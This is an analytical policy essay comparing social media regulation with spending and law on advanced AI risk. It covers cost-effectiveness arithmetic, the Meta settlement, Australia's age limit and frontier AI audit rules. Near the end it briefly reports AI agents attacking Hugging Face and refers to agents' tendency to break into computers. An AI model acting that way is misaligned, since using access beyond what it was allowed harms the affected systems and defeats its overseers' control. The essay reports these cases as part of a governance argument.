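Suppose the British government spends £100m on reducing harm to young social media users, at £100 each, and so reaches 1 million of them. Suppose their wellbeing improves by 0.05 standard deviations (SD) for a year, close to what adults gained by giving up Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. To compare this with deaths, both need the same unit. Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year in full health. Suppose that an improvement of a whole standard deviation for a year is worth 0.2 QALYs. Then the programme gains:

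1,000,000 × 0.05 × 1 year × 0.2 = 10,000 QALYs

That is £10,000 per QALY. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence long used a threshold of £20,000 to £30,000 for medical treatments, which rose to £25,000 to £35,000 in 2026. The programme would therefore be good value on these assumptions.

Now suppose an AI catastrophe would kill half of Britain's roughly 70 million people, and that each would lose 40 years of healthy life. The loss would be 1.4 billion QALYs. Another £100m spent on preparing for advanced AI would match the social media programme if it reduced the probability of that catastrophe by:

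10,000 ÷ 1,400,000,000 = about 1 in 140,000

Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Input | Starting value | New value | Break-even cut in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None changed | | | 1 in 140,000 |
| Young people reached | 1 million | 200,000 | 1 in 700,000 |
| Gain in wellbeing | 0.05 SD | 0.1 SD | 1 in 70,000 |
| Duration of the gain | 1 year | 5 years | 1 in 28,000 |
| Worth of 1 SD for a year | 0.2 QALYs | 0.05 QALYs | 1 in 560,000 |
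| Teenage deaths prevented, at 60 years each | 0 | 50 | 1 in 108,000 |
| Share of people the catastrophe kills | Half | 1% | 1 in 2,800 |
| Healthy years lost per death | 40 | 20 | 1 in 70,000 |
| Discount for a catastrophe ten years away | None | 3% a year | 1 in 104,000 |
| Whose deaths count | 70 million Britons | 8 billion people | 1 in 16 million |

Each social media input changes the answer by a factor of five or less. The size of the catastrophe and the choice of whose deaths to count change it far more. An official who fears an attack that kills 1% of the country needs AI spending to achieve fifty times as much as one who fears a disaster that kills half of it.

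Published estimates give some idea of what £100m, or roughly $130m, might achieve. If the 0.1 percentage point reduction from Shulman and Thornley's $400bn package were proportional to spending, $130m would cut the risk by about 1 in 3 million. On Jones's assumptions, it would cut the risk by about 1 in 70 million. Both reductions are far smaller than 1 in 140,000, so a government that counted only British lives would choose the social media programme. A government that counted everyone would choose AI on Shulman and Thornley's figure, but social media on Jones's.

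Those rates probably understate what a first £100m could do. They are averages over very large programmes, and Jones's comes from an assumption about what an entire year's GDP would achieve, which is a poor guide to the best project available now. But the social media figure could also be too low, because a platform that makes its app safer for British teenagers may also make it safer in other countries.

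Countries also spend too little when they count only their own citizens. Shulman and Thornley describe a measure that would cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. It would be too expensive for the United States alone on their conservative figures, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

### Made-up probabilities

One objection is that all these probabilities are made up. Forecasters with good records and AI experts differ by a factor of eight on the risk of extinction, and there is no series of past AI catastrophes to check their estimates against. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) adds that work like Jones's assumes a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would harm people, without examining what it would gain by doing so. If such a system had reasons to cooperate, the risk would be lower, but a person could still use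 AI to make a weapon.

Shulman and Thornley reply that near misses, statistical models and trends in technology can all inform an estimate, and that the estimate often needs only to exceed some low value. This is a fair defence of the claim that the risk is worth worrying about, but it helps less with estimating how far a particular project would reduce the risk, which is what the budget depends on.

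Officials can make that number easier to discuss by splitting it up. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a certain danger arises, a 5% chance that a research project finds a safeguard against it, a 20% chance that developers adopt the safeguard and a 10% chance that it then makes the difference. Multiplying these gives 1 in 50,000, which is higher than the 1 in 140,000 in the example. But halving all four, which no evidence could rule out, gives 1 in 800,000, which is lower. Splitting the estimate lets people see which step they disagree about and sometimes check it, though it doesn't make the estimate accurate.

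*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts what would happen if governments and organisations made pragmatic efforts to reduce AI risks. The experts thought that the chance of catastrophic outcomes would fall by 8 percentage points, to 9%, for misaligned AI and by 9 points, to 12%, for weapons and cyberattacks. These large reductions suggest that the experts don't consider the problem hopeless. But they are judgements about a broad scenario, so a minister couldn't use them to work out how much £100m would reduce the risks.

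### Too few people to spend it on

The supply of qualified people also limits how much money can be spent well. Jones's minimum of 1% of American GDP, or $310bn a year, would pay a million people $310,000 each. Shulman and Thornley estimated a few years ago that less than $100m a year was spent on catastrophic AI risk, so Jones's minimum would have been more than 3,000 times as much. A field can't grow that fast without hiring people who don't know the subject. Much of the first extra money would raise the pay of existing specialists or move them from one employer to another.

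The shortage of qualified people is a strong reason to avoid a sudden huge budget, but only a weak reason to avoid steady growth. Governments can pay for doctoral places and computing power now, and train the people who would use a larger budget later. The shortage also affects work on social media harms, since child psychologists take years to train. For both problems, the number of people who can do the work well may limit useful spending more than any estimate of the harm does.

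### Paying to find out

Early research can be worth funding even when a large programme isn't. Suppose a £10bn programme has a 10% chance of being worth £50bn and a 90% chance of being worth nothing. Its expected benefit is £5bn, which is less than its cost, so the government should turn it down. Now suppose £100m of research would reveal in advance whether the programme works. The government would have a 10% chance of gaining £40bn after paying for the programme, so the research is worth £4bn on average. If the research had only a 50% chance of producing a clear answer, it would still be worth £2bn, twenty times its cost.

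Uncertainty is a reason to fund measurement first, such as tests of AI systems for dangerous abilities or trials of safeguards. A long school trial on social media is worth funding for the same reason, because it could save governments from years of useless rules. This research is worth paying for only if the results arrive in time and someone acts on them, and studies of AI go out of date quickly.

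Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, gives another reason to start early. In Gan's model of a single AI company, safety knowledge lowers the danger at every later stage, so knowledge gained earlier helps at more stages. If the chance of catastrophe is 75% when the company goes at full speed, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts it to 51%. The same policy cuts a 25% chance to 14%. Gan stresses that these figures describe a scenario built from judgements about risk and aren't estimates of the real probability. The argument for starting early doesn't depend on these figures, but it assumes that useful safety research is possible before the dangerous systems exist.

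### When tiny chances take over the budget

Expected-value reasoning can go badly wrong when the possible loss is vast. If 100 trillion people might live in the future, a project that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a trillion saves 100 lives on average. Almost anyone can claim that their project does this, and nobody can prove otherwise, so a government that accepted such claims would soon fund nothing else.

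Most experts' estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe aren't small enough to justify ignoring it. But the effect of one grant on that risk is tiny and hard to check, so wishful thinking can easily lead funders to overestimate it.

Shulman and Thornley propose counting what living people would pay. People have limited incomes, so the total is limited too, however many descendants they might have. Citizens who care about future generations can still add to it. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, that would fund $1.65bn a year of measures such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild. This is a sensible rule for a democracy, though some will object that it makes humanity's survival depend on what voters happen to want.

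*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a different limit, which Gordon and Loeb worked out for information security in 2002. Under broad assumptions, an organisation should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it expects, and often much less, because the last weaknesses are the most expensive to fix. In Jones's main case, the expected loss is 1% of 120 years of consumption, or 1.2 years, so the limit is 0.44 of a year in total, or 4.4% of GDP a year for ten years. This is another sign that 15.8% is too high. The limit doesn't solve the larger problem, though, because it rises with the size of the loss one imagines.

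Efforts to prevent other unlikely catastrophes also compete for the same money. A minister who accepts a small chance of disaster as a reason to fund AI safety has to accept the same reason for funding work on pandemics and nuclear war, where a government may have better evidence about which measures work.

### Waiting when damage is permanent

A society can also reduce risk by adopting a technology more slowly, which costs it some of the benefits instead of public money. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask when that is worthwhile. In their model, a new technology makes the economy grow faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some industries that have adopted it won't be able to go back. An industry should wait as long as:

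gain from a year's use < chance of disaster that year × chance of being unable to go back × cost of being stuck

Acemoglu and Lensman's example starts with a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, so the chance of a disaster in the first year is about 1%. Half of the industries that use the technology can't stop using it. Suppose a hospital system that got stuck would lose 300 times its yearly gain from using AI. Its expected loss from a year of use is 1% × 50% × 300, or 1.5 years' gain. That is more than the one year's gain it would get, so it should wait. Each year without a disaster makes the technology look safer. After about 16 years, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen to 10% and the expected loss to 0.75 years' gain, so the hospital system should adopt it. A company making holiday brochures that would lose only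 100 times its yearly gain should adopt it immediately.

In the full model, being stuck also does more harm as the technology improves. The old technology brings growth of 2% a year. If the new one brings 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years, and if it brings 3.8%, almost 60. A better technology calls for more caution in this model because its misuse does more damage, and because its benefits are so far in the future that a short delay loses little of them.

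Companies left to themselves adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman mention disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. They suggest taxing use of the technology according to the harm it could do in each industry, or barring it from the most dangerous industries until it has proved fairly safe.

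These conclusions assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology, which may not hold for AI. If people discover the problems mainly through use, trying it early in a few places may be safer than waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this and add that faster adoption could be best if rules can prevent misuse. Their 40 and 60 years come from an example, so they can't serve as a timetable. The model also covers only adoption, not dangers that arise inside an AI company before release.

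Delay also has drawbacks. In earlier work that Jones summarises in the August 2025 slides, fairly cautious people would accept a chance of extinction of only about 2% or less in return for economic growth of 10% a year. If AI also halved death rates by curing diseases such as cancer, they would accept around 25%, because dying of cancer is as bad for them as being killed by AI. Gan cites research by Trammell and Aschenbrenner showing that faster progress can lower the total risk if staying at the current level of technology is also dangerous. The case for waiting is therefore strongest where the damage would be permanent, the benefits can wait, and someone will use the extra time to learn.

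## Why social media law came late, and what the same delay would cost with AI

Social media spread for nearly twenty years before governments did much to control it. According to the precursor argument, the delay happened because people depended heavily on the platforms by the time the damage was obvious. This is partly right, but a 1996 American law, research that companies kept private, and slow legal procedure explain at least as much of the delay. Only some of these causes apply to AI.

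### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission on motor cars in the 1900s, which thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads. Nobody on the commission could foresee that towns would be built around the car, and by the time this was clear, it was too late to change where the houses stood.

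A toy calculation shows how the two halves of the dilemma interact. Suppose people learn about a technology's harm steadily and understand all of it after ten years. Over the same ten years, the share of the harm that they could still prevent falls steadily from all of it to none. If they act after t years, they can prevent this share:

(t/10) × (1 − t/10)

The preventable share is zero at the start, rises to 25% in year five and falls back to zero at the end. If people learned twice as fast, they could prevent 50% by acting in year five. Keeping the technology easy to change for twenty years would also let them prevent 50%, but only by acting in year ten. Collingridge mostly recommended the second approach, choosing designs and policies that people can reverse.

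### From mass use to enforcement

Facebook passed a billion monthly users in October 2012, eight years after it opened at Harvard. The main legal steps came much later.

| Date | Step | Main reason it came no sooner |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Newspaper publishes Facebook's internal research | Missing data |
| November 2022 | EU's Digital Services Act enters into force | Legal immunity under older EU law |
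| October 2023 | Britain passes the Online Safety Act | Free-speech objections |
| October 2023 | American states sue Meta in federal court | Missing data, then a two-year investigation |
| October 2025 | First British fine under the act, £20,000 for the message board 4chan | Ofcom had to write detailed codes first |
| December 2025 | First EU fine under its act, €120m for X | Two-year investigation |
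| March 2026 | Juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles find against Meta | Legal immunity |
| August 2026 | States settle with Meta | Legal immunity and disputed science |

The legal immunity in the American cases comes from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996. It stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. Someone libelled in a letter can sue the newspaper that prints it, but if the same letter is posted on Facebook, they can sue only the person who wrote it. Courts read the law broadly, and for years it defeated most claims against platforms. Lawyers eventually avoided it by suing over the product's design, such as endless scrolling and night-time notifications, instead of over the posts, though Section 230 still narrowed the states' case against Meta.

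The data were missing because only Facebook had them. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied thousands of internal documents and gave them to the *Wall Street Journal*. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) traces the states' investigation back to the newspaper's reports. The slide was weak scientific evidence because the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, as Facebook pointed out, and relied on their survey answers. It mattered legally because it suggested that the company knew about a problem it had played down in public.

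Free-speech law slowed governments in several countries. British ministers wanted platforms to deal with legal material that was harmful to adults, but dropped the idea in late 2022 after a long argument. In September 2023, a federal judge blocked a California law on the design of online services for children because it probably violated the First Amendment. More recently, France's top court blocked a ban on social media for children under 15, according to Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia’s Social Media Ban*.

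Lobbying is the hardest cause to measure. The US Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House of Representatives never voted on it. Technology companies lobbied against the bill, and civil liberties groups and some House leaders also objected, saying it would lead to censorship. Nobody can say whether the bill would have passed without the companies' lobbying.

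Disputed science may have delayed the states less than one would expect, because their charges against Meta don't require proof that Instagram makes the average teenager unhappy. They accused the company of misleading the public and of collecting data on children under 13 without parental consent. In June 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the case before trial. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* reports that she also found that, if the federal rules on notice and parental consent applied to Meta, the company hadn't met them.

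Dependence on the platforms played a smaller part in this delay than the precursor argument implies. Before 2021, the main obstacles were legal immunity and ignorance. After the documents became public in 2021, the federal case took 25 months to bring and another 34 to finish. Most of that time went to ordinary legal work, which would have taken just as long if Instagram had been half the size.

### What the states won

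The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026, and the two sides settled eight days later. Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026). Her approval covers the 29 states in the federal case. The wider agreement includes 47 states, some of which had sued in their own courts. Meta admits no wrongdoing.

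Reports of the deal's value differ depending on what they include. Meta expects to pay the states $12.2 billion over ten years. This rises to $17.1 billion if YouTube and TikTok accept similar safety measures and pay a similar sum, and a separate deal with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion. The $12.2 billion is $1.22 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

The settlement's product changes may matter more than the money. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists them. By default, users under 18 get two hours a day, no access between midnight and 6am, and no notifications at night or during school hours. Only a parent can lift the time limit or the night block. Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers, offer them a feed that isn't personalised, and ban filters that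 imitate cosmetic surgery. An independent auditor with access to company data and staff will report to the states.

If rival platforms agree to similar terms, the daily limit drops to one hour and the night block grows to nine hours. The states evidently accepted that Meta would fear losing teenagers to TikTok if it went further alone. That supports the precursor argument's commercial claim that competition stops any one company from doing better, and it also shows one way a court can deal with the problem.

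No large trial has tested whether a two-hour default improves teenagers' health, so it is too early to call the settlement a success, and it leaves a lot undone. Florida is going to trial on its own, and New Mexico has a $375 million jury verdict and a further $567 million award to pay for remedies. Individuals and school districts can still sue, but the settlement sets no precedent that would help them. Even so, a court imposed new defaults on two of the world's largest platforms 22 years after Facebook opened, so late control was possible, although it was slow and expensive, as Collingridge predicted.

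### Australia's age limit

Australia took a blunter approach. Since 10 December 2025, ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalty. Companies removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of that month, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. This figure overstates how many children lost an account they were using, because many children have several accounts and some of the closed accounts were already dormant.

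A better test comes from eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the first report of a two-year evaluation with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. The regulator surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15, and their parents, just before the law took effect and again about three months after.

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Child has an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
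| Child used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Child thinks most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Child thinks those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parent doesn't know the child has used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Account ownership among children fell by about a fifth, but use fell by only about a twentieth. Use fell less because a child can watch YouTube without logging in, or borrow a brother's phone. Half of the children who still had accounts said the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age. Fewer had needed to trick the platform, though 37% had listed their age as 16 or over.

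eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) reports that an earlier survey of 898 parents found a much larger drop in account-holding, from 49.7% to 31.3%. That survey covered slightly younger children, which may explain part of the difference. But the share of parents who don't know what their children are doing also rose, so some of the accounts that disappeared in the parents' answers probably still existed. For that reason, the children's own answers are more reliable.

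The most encouraging result is a moderate change in children's beliefs about each other's social media use, though the survey doesn't show whether it will last. In Bursztyn and colleagues' study, college students wanted money to quit TikTok on their own but would have paid for everyone, including themselves, to quit together. A law that makes social media seem less universal could therefore make it easier to quit even before most children have left.

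The evaluation can't yet show whether keeping children off social media is good for them, because most of them were still using the platforms. As one would expect in that case, most reported little or no change in their wellbeing. The evaluation also has no comparison group of Australian children who weren't subject to the law. The children were a few months older at the second survey, and older children are more likely to have accounts, so the fall in account-holding may be slightly understated. Later surveys will follow more than 4,000 families until the end of 2027.

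Independent researchers at the University of Newcastle reached a similar result. They followed 408 Australians aged 12 to 17 and reported in the *BMJ* that over 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months. They found insufficient evidence of a substantial early effect.

Enforcement powers have since become stronger. In March the regulator opened investigations into Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and aimed to decide on action by the middle of the year. A law that received assent on 11 September then gave it stronger powers to demand evidence, according to Biometric Update's *Australia expands eSafety powers, doubles penalties in platform accountability push* (2026). The same law doubled the maximum fine to about A$100 million. In October the communications minister, Anika Wells, said she expected court action against all five platforms.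 By early November, eleven months after the limit began, the government was still preparing its case. The High Court was also hearing a challenge from Reddit and a civil liberties group that could strike down the whole law, and it has yet to rule.

Meta replies that the survey is out of date. According to Bloomberg's *Meta Says It's Shut Down 750,000 Youth Accounts in Australia*, the company says it has now removed more than 750,000 Instagram and Facebook accounts, but it removed two-thirds of them before the law took effect. Meta didn't say how many under-16s it thinks still have accounts.

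If half of the children who kept accounts never met an age check, Australia's age limit has mostly tested whether companies would apply it. The results so far therefore don't prove that governments can't remove a technology once children's lives depend on it. Wells told the National Press Club that "the law is not failing – platforms are failing to comply with the law". Her own government's lawyer was more careful, telling the High Court it was unclear whether the age checks didn't work or the platforms hadn't used them properly, according to The Straits Times' *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step, says government*.

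Stricter checks would distinguish between the two explanations, but they also have drawbacks. Two researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, writing with danah boyd of Cornell, argue that stricter checks would force people to hand over identity documents and push children to sites with fewer moderators. There are small signs of the second effect in the regulator's data, where use of Reddit rose from 6.1% to 9.4% and use of Pinterest, which the limit doesn't cover, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%.

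### Thirty-four months of AI progress

The states sued Meta in October 2023 and settled in August 2026, 34 months later. Suppose a state sues an AI company and the case takes just as long. Suppose also that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person, doubles every four months, which is close to several recent estimates. Then:

34 ÷ 4 = 8.5 doublings

2^8.5 ≈ 360

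If the best model could do one-hour tasks when the state filed its suit, the best model when the suit ended could do tasks of about 360 hours, or nine working weeks. This estimate depends heavily on how long it takes for the length of tasks models can do to double.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 34 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 9.4 | 700-fold |
| 4 months | 8.5 | 360-fold |
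| 7 months | 4.9 | 29-fold |
| 12 months | 2.8 | 7-fold |

While the states' case was running, AI improved at close to the pace shown in the faster rows. GPT-4 was the leading model when they sued, and METR's original paper on time horizons estimated that it could finish tasks that take people about five minutes. By November 2026 the best models could reportedly finish tasks of about a working week, nearly 500 times as long. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of tasks, and both cover only well-defined technical work, which is what AI does best.

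The calculation assumes steady growth, so it gives unrealistic results over too long a period. Counting from the first newspaper reports in September 2021 instead of the lawsuit gives 59 months, or almost 15 doublings, and the resulting 28,000-fold increase is not a sound basis for planning.

It also assumes that longer tasks are what matter in law, which is only sometimes true. Instagram in 2026 is recognisably the product that the states complained about in 2023, so a rule about notifications can still apply to it. A ruling on how a particular AI model behaved in 2023 would concern a model its developer had long since withdrawn. But a ruling that a company lied about its safety tests would be just as useful after 34 months.

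A 360-fold increase in task length also doesn't mean 360 times the harm. Harm could grow much more slowly, or stop growing if defences improve. But even slow growth makes finishing a case early more valuable. Suppose a product does one unit of harm a month and a case lasts 34 months. Finishing a year earlier would prevent 12 of the 34 units, or 35%. Now suppose the monthly harm starts at one unit and doubles every year. The total comes to about 106 units, and finishing a year earlier would prevent about 62 of them, or 58%. The share is larger because growing harm is concentrated near the end of the delay.

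### Rules that came too early

The history of social media law also shows the risk of haste, because an early law can be as hard to change as an established technology. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, eight years before Facebook existed, with message boards in mind. It wanted to let websites remove offensive posts without becoming liable for the ones they missed, which was sensible at the time. The law later protected companies whose software chose what billions of people saw, and by then an entire industry had reason to defend it.

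The children's privacy law that the states used against Meta dates from 1998. Congress was worried about websites that collected children's personal details, so it required parental consent for users under 13. Most large platforms responded by banning under-13s in their terms and asking new users for a date of birth, which children could easily falsify. The companies had a legal reason not to check ages too carefully, because their duties depended largely on knowing that a user was a child.

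Something similar nearly happened with AI. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, sorted systems by their use, such as marking exams or screening job applicants. It had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out nineteen months later, and legislators had to add such rules during the negotiations. If the act had passed quickly, it would not have covered the most important AI products.

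Section 230 and the privacy law suggest that AI laws should include a date by which legislators must reconsider them, not that governments should wait until they understand AI better. Neither law had such a date, and Congress left the core of both in place for more than 25 years. Australia's age limit has an independent review due within two years and an evaluation that began before the law took effect, so if the limit doesn't work, Australians will have data showing that.

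### Why AI law could come sooner

In some respects, law has already come faster for AI than it did for social media. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, 20 months after ChatGPT's release, and California had a frontier AI law within three years of that release. Britain's Online Safety Act came 19 years after Facebook launched. In November 2026, Australia's parliament passed a Digital Duty of Care that covers AI chatbots, games and social media (Goel 2026, *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions*). When it takes effect a year later, chatbots in Australia will have gone five years without such a duty, compared with more than twenty for Facebook.

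Enforcement adds more delay after a law passes, as the gap between Britain's act and its first fine shows. But two of the causes that delayed platform law look weaker for AI. Section 230 covers what other people post, and a chatbot's answers come from the company that runs it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said it doesn't protect companies from claims over what their own AI writes, though the Supreme Court hasn't settled the point. Free-speech law may also help AI companies less than it helped platforms. In May 2025 the federal judge in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI refused, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. A free-speech defense would be even weaker for an AI agent that broke into a company's computers.

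Lobbying against AI law is unlikely to be weaker than lobbying against social media law, since the industry came close to winning a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025. Disputed science could delay AI law more than it delayed the case against Meta. Teenagers could at least describe what Instagram had done to them, but a law to prevent loss of control over AI has to be based on tests and forecasts that experts interpret in opposite ways.

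Missing data is the cause of delay most likely to recur with AI in a worse form. With Instagram, the company knew things that outsiders didn't, and one employee could reveal them by photographing internal documents. An AI developer may not know what its own systems have done. OpenAI noticed its agents' attack on Hugging Face six days after it had ended, so for those six days there was no document about it to leak.

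## Which platform rules carry over to advanced AI

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outsiders a way to learn what platforms know without waiting for a leak. Very large platforms must assess their own risks, pay for independent audits and share data with researchers. Other platform rules rely on a duty of care, lawsuits, whistleblowers or age checks. Each of these measures has some counterpart for frontier AI developers. But platform rules are designed for services that people already use, and an AI model can do damage before it is released.

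### Risk assessment

The act counts a platform or search engine as very large once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires such a service to look for "systemic risks" in its design, functioning and use at least once a year, as legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines* sets out. It must also do this before adding any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. A company that wanted its video app to start playing clips automatically to teenagers at night would have to consider their health first, and Article 35 would require it to reduce the risks it found.

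The counterpart for AI is the frontier AI framework, a document that explains how a developer will recognise and respond to dangerous abilities in its models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one. According to Brookings, the topics it must cover include outside assessments, incident response and protection of unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

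A platform can study the complaints and behaviour of millions of users, but an AI developer has to predict what a model will be able to do, and the model's abilities can change during training. The state laws also concentrate on catastrophes. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident, so a developer could comply without considering an accident that might kill 40 people.

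### Independent audit

Article 37 makes very large platforms pay for an audit every year. According to the text in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), auditors get access to all relevant data and premises. Their fee can't depend on the result, and they can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. Their opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. After either of the last two, the company has a month to say what it will change or justify ignoring the auditor's recommendations. EU rules reproduced by Lexaris ask auditors to be highly but not absolutely confident that they have missed no false statements or omissions.

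Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares these audits to those under the Digital Services Act. They apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The version the state senate passed (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) bans financial ties between auditor and developer. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid copying them.

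The weak point is that the auditor reports on whether the developer has followed the law's rules on frameworks, but the developer writes its own framework. If a company promises one test of hacking ability before each release and runs one, the auditor can report full compliance even if one test is far too few. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), says legislators must first define what an AI audit would measure. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, calls the danger "compliance without control", meaning that companies get better at paperwork while the harm continues.

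Under both laws, companies also choose and pay their auditors. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee is fixed. Illinois already plans to charge developers for the cost of running its act, so it could also collect the audit fees and assign the auditors itself.

### Researcher access

Article 40 lets regulators demand a platform's data and an explanation of how its algorithms work and how the company tests them. Researchers can get data too if they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interests, disclose their funding and promise to publish their results free of charge. A regulator approves each project. The platform then has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would endanger security or confidential information.

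In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026) explains why researchers need a legal right to data access. Luca Belli co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team in 2017, when platforms were starting to give researchers access voluntarily. But Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers in 2021, Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking posts, in 2024.

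None of the three state laws on frontier AI gives researchers a similar right. Such a right would help with studying chatbots, because only the user and the company can see a conversation, though researchers would have to protect users' privacy. It would be harder to apply to dangerous abilities, because a model's weights, unlike a set of Facebook posts, let anyone who has them run the model and remove its safeguards. Approved researchers could instead study the model on the developer's own computers, provided the law stopped the developer from choosing what they saw.

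### Who checks frontier developers

| Rule | Who checks the company's claims | When | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act (platforms) | Auditor hired by the company, then regulators | Every year | 6% of worldwide turnover | In force |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office | When it decides to | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August |
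| California SB 53 | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can sue | After a suspected violation | $1m per violation | In force since January |
| New York RAISE Act | A new state office; the attorney general can sue | After a report or suspected violation | $1m, then $3m | Starts in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditor hired by the company | Every year | $1m, then $3m | Starts in January 2027; audits from 2028 |
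| White House accord | Auditor or evaluator working with the company | No set date | None | Signed in September; voluntary |

The AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of those with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. These developers must test the models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. California's law requires developers to publish a report with each new model and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using models internally, according to the bill text hosted by Sidley. New York's law is similar, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

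For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $1.2 billion under the Digital Services Act and $600 million under the AI Act. A first violation in New York or Illinois would cost it at most $1 million, or 0.005% of its revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York cut its penalties from $10 million and $30 million, and a California Assembly analysis shows that California cut its own from $10 million. Publicity probably deters a large developer more than a $1 million fine does.

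Belli argues that AI rules repeat the mistake made with social media. Under the AI Act and SB 53, he says, the company runs the tests, chooses the method, decides what counts as harmful and publishes its own framework. He prefers the model of European food law, in which legislators define what "safe" means and public inspectors take samples.

He is right about California. He is a little hard on the AI Act, because the AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself, although companies still do the routine testing. He also leaves out Illinois, whose audits address part of his complaint. His comparison with food is weaker. An inspector can count bacteria and compare the number with a legal limit, but nobody has agreed on a limit for an AI agent's tendency to break into computers, or on a reliable way to measure it.

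President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September. It has four layers: controls during training and deployment, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes part of the deal as "police yourselves".

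A separate executive order from June asks developers to let the government see advanced models a month before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). An earlier draft asked for 90 days. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies wrote to Trump that the framework for these reviews was voluntary and still unpublished. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell what the government was looking for or what would happen if it found it.

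### Duty of care and product liability

A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable steps against harm it can foresee. Britain's Online Safety Act applies this idea to illegal content and to children. Ofcom publishes codes that describe acceptable steps, and it can fine a platform up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. This approach is flexible because legislators don't have to list every harmful feature in advance.

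No American state has imposed a general duty of care on frontier developers. California's legislature passed one in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The EU AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks comes closest to a general duty of care. A court or regulator applying such a duty would have to decide what a careful developer would have done, with only a few companies for comparison. If all of them ran their tests carelessly, a careless developer could appear to have met the duty.

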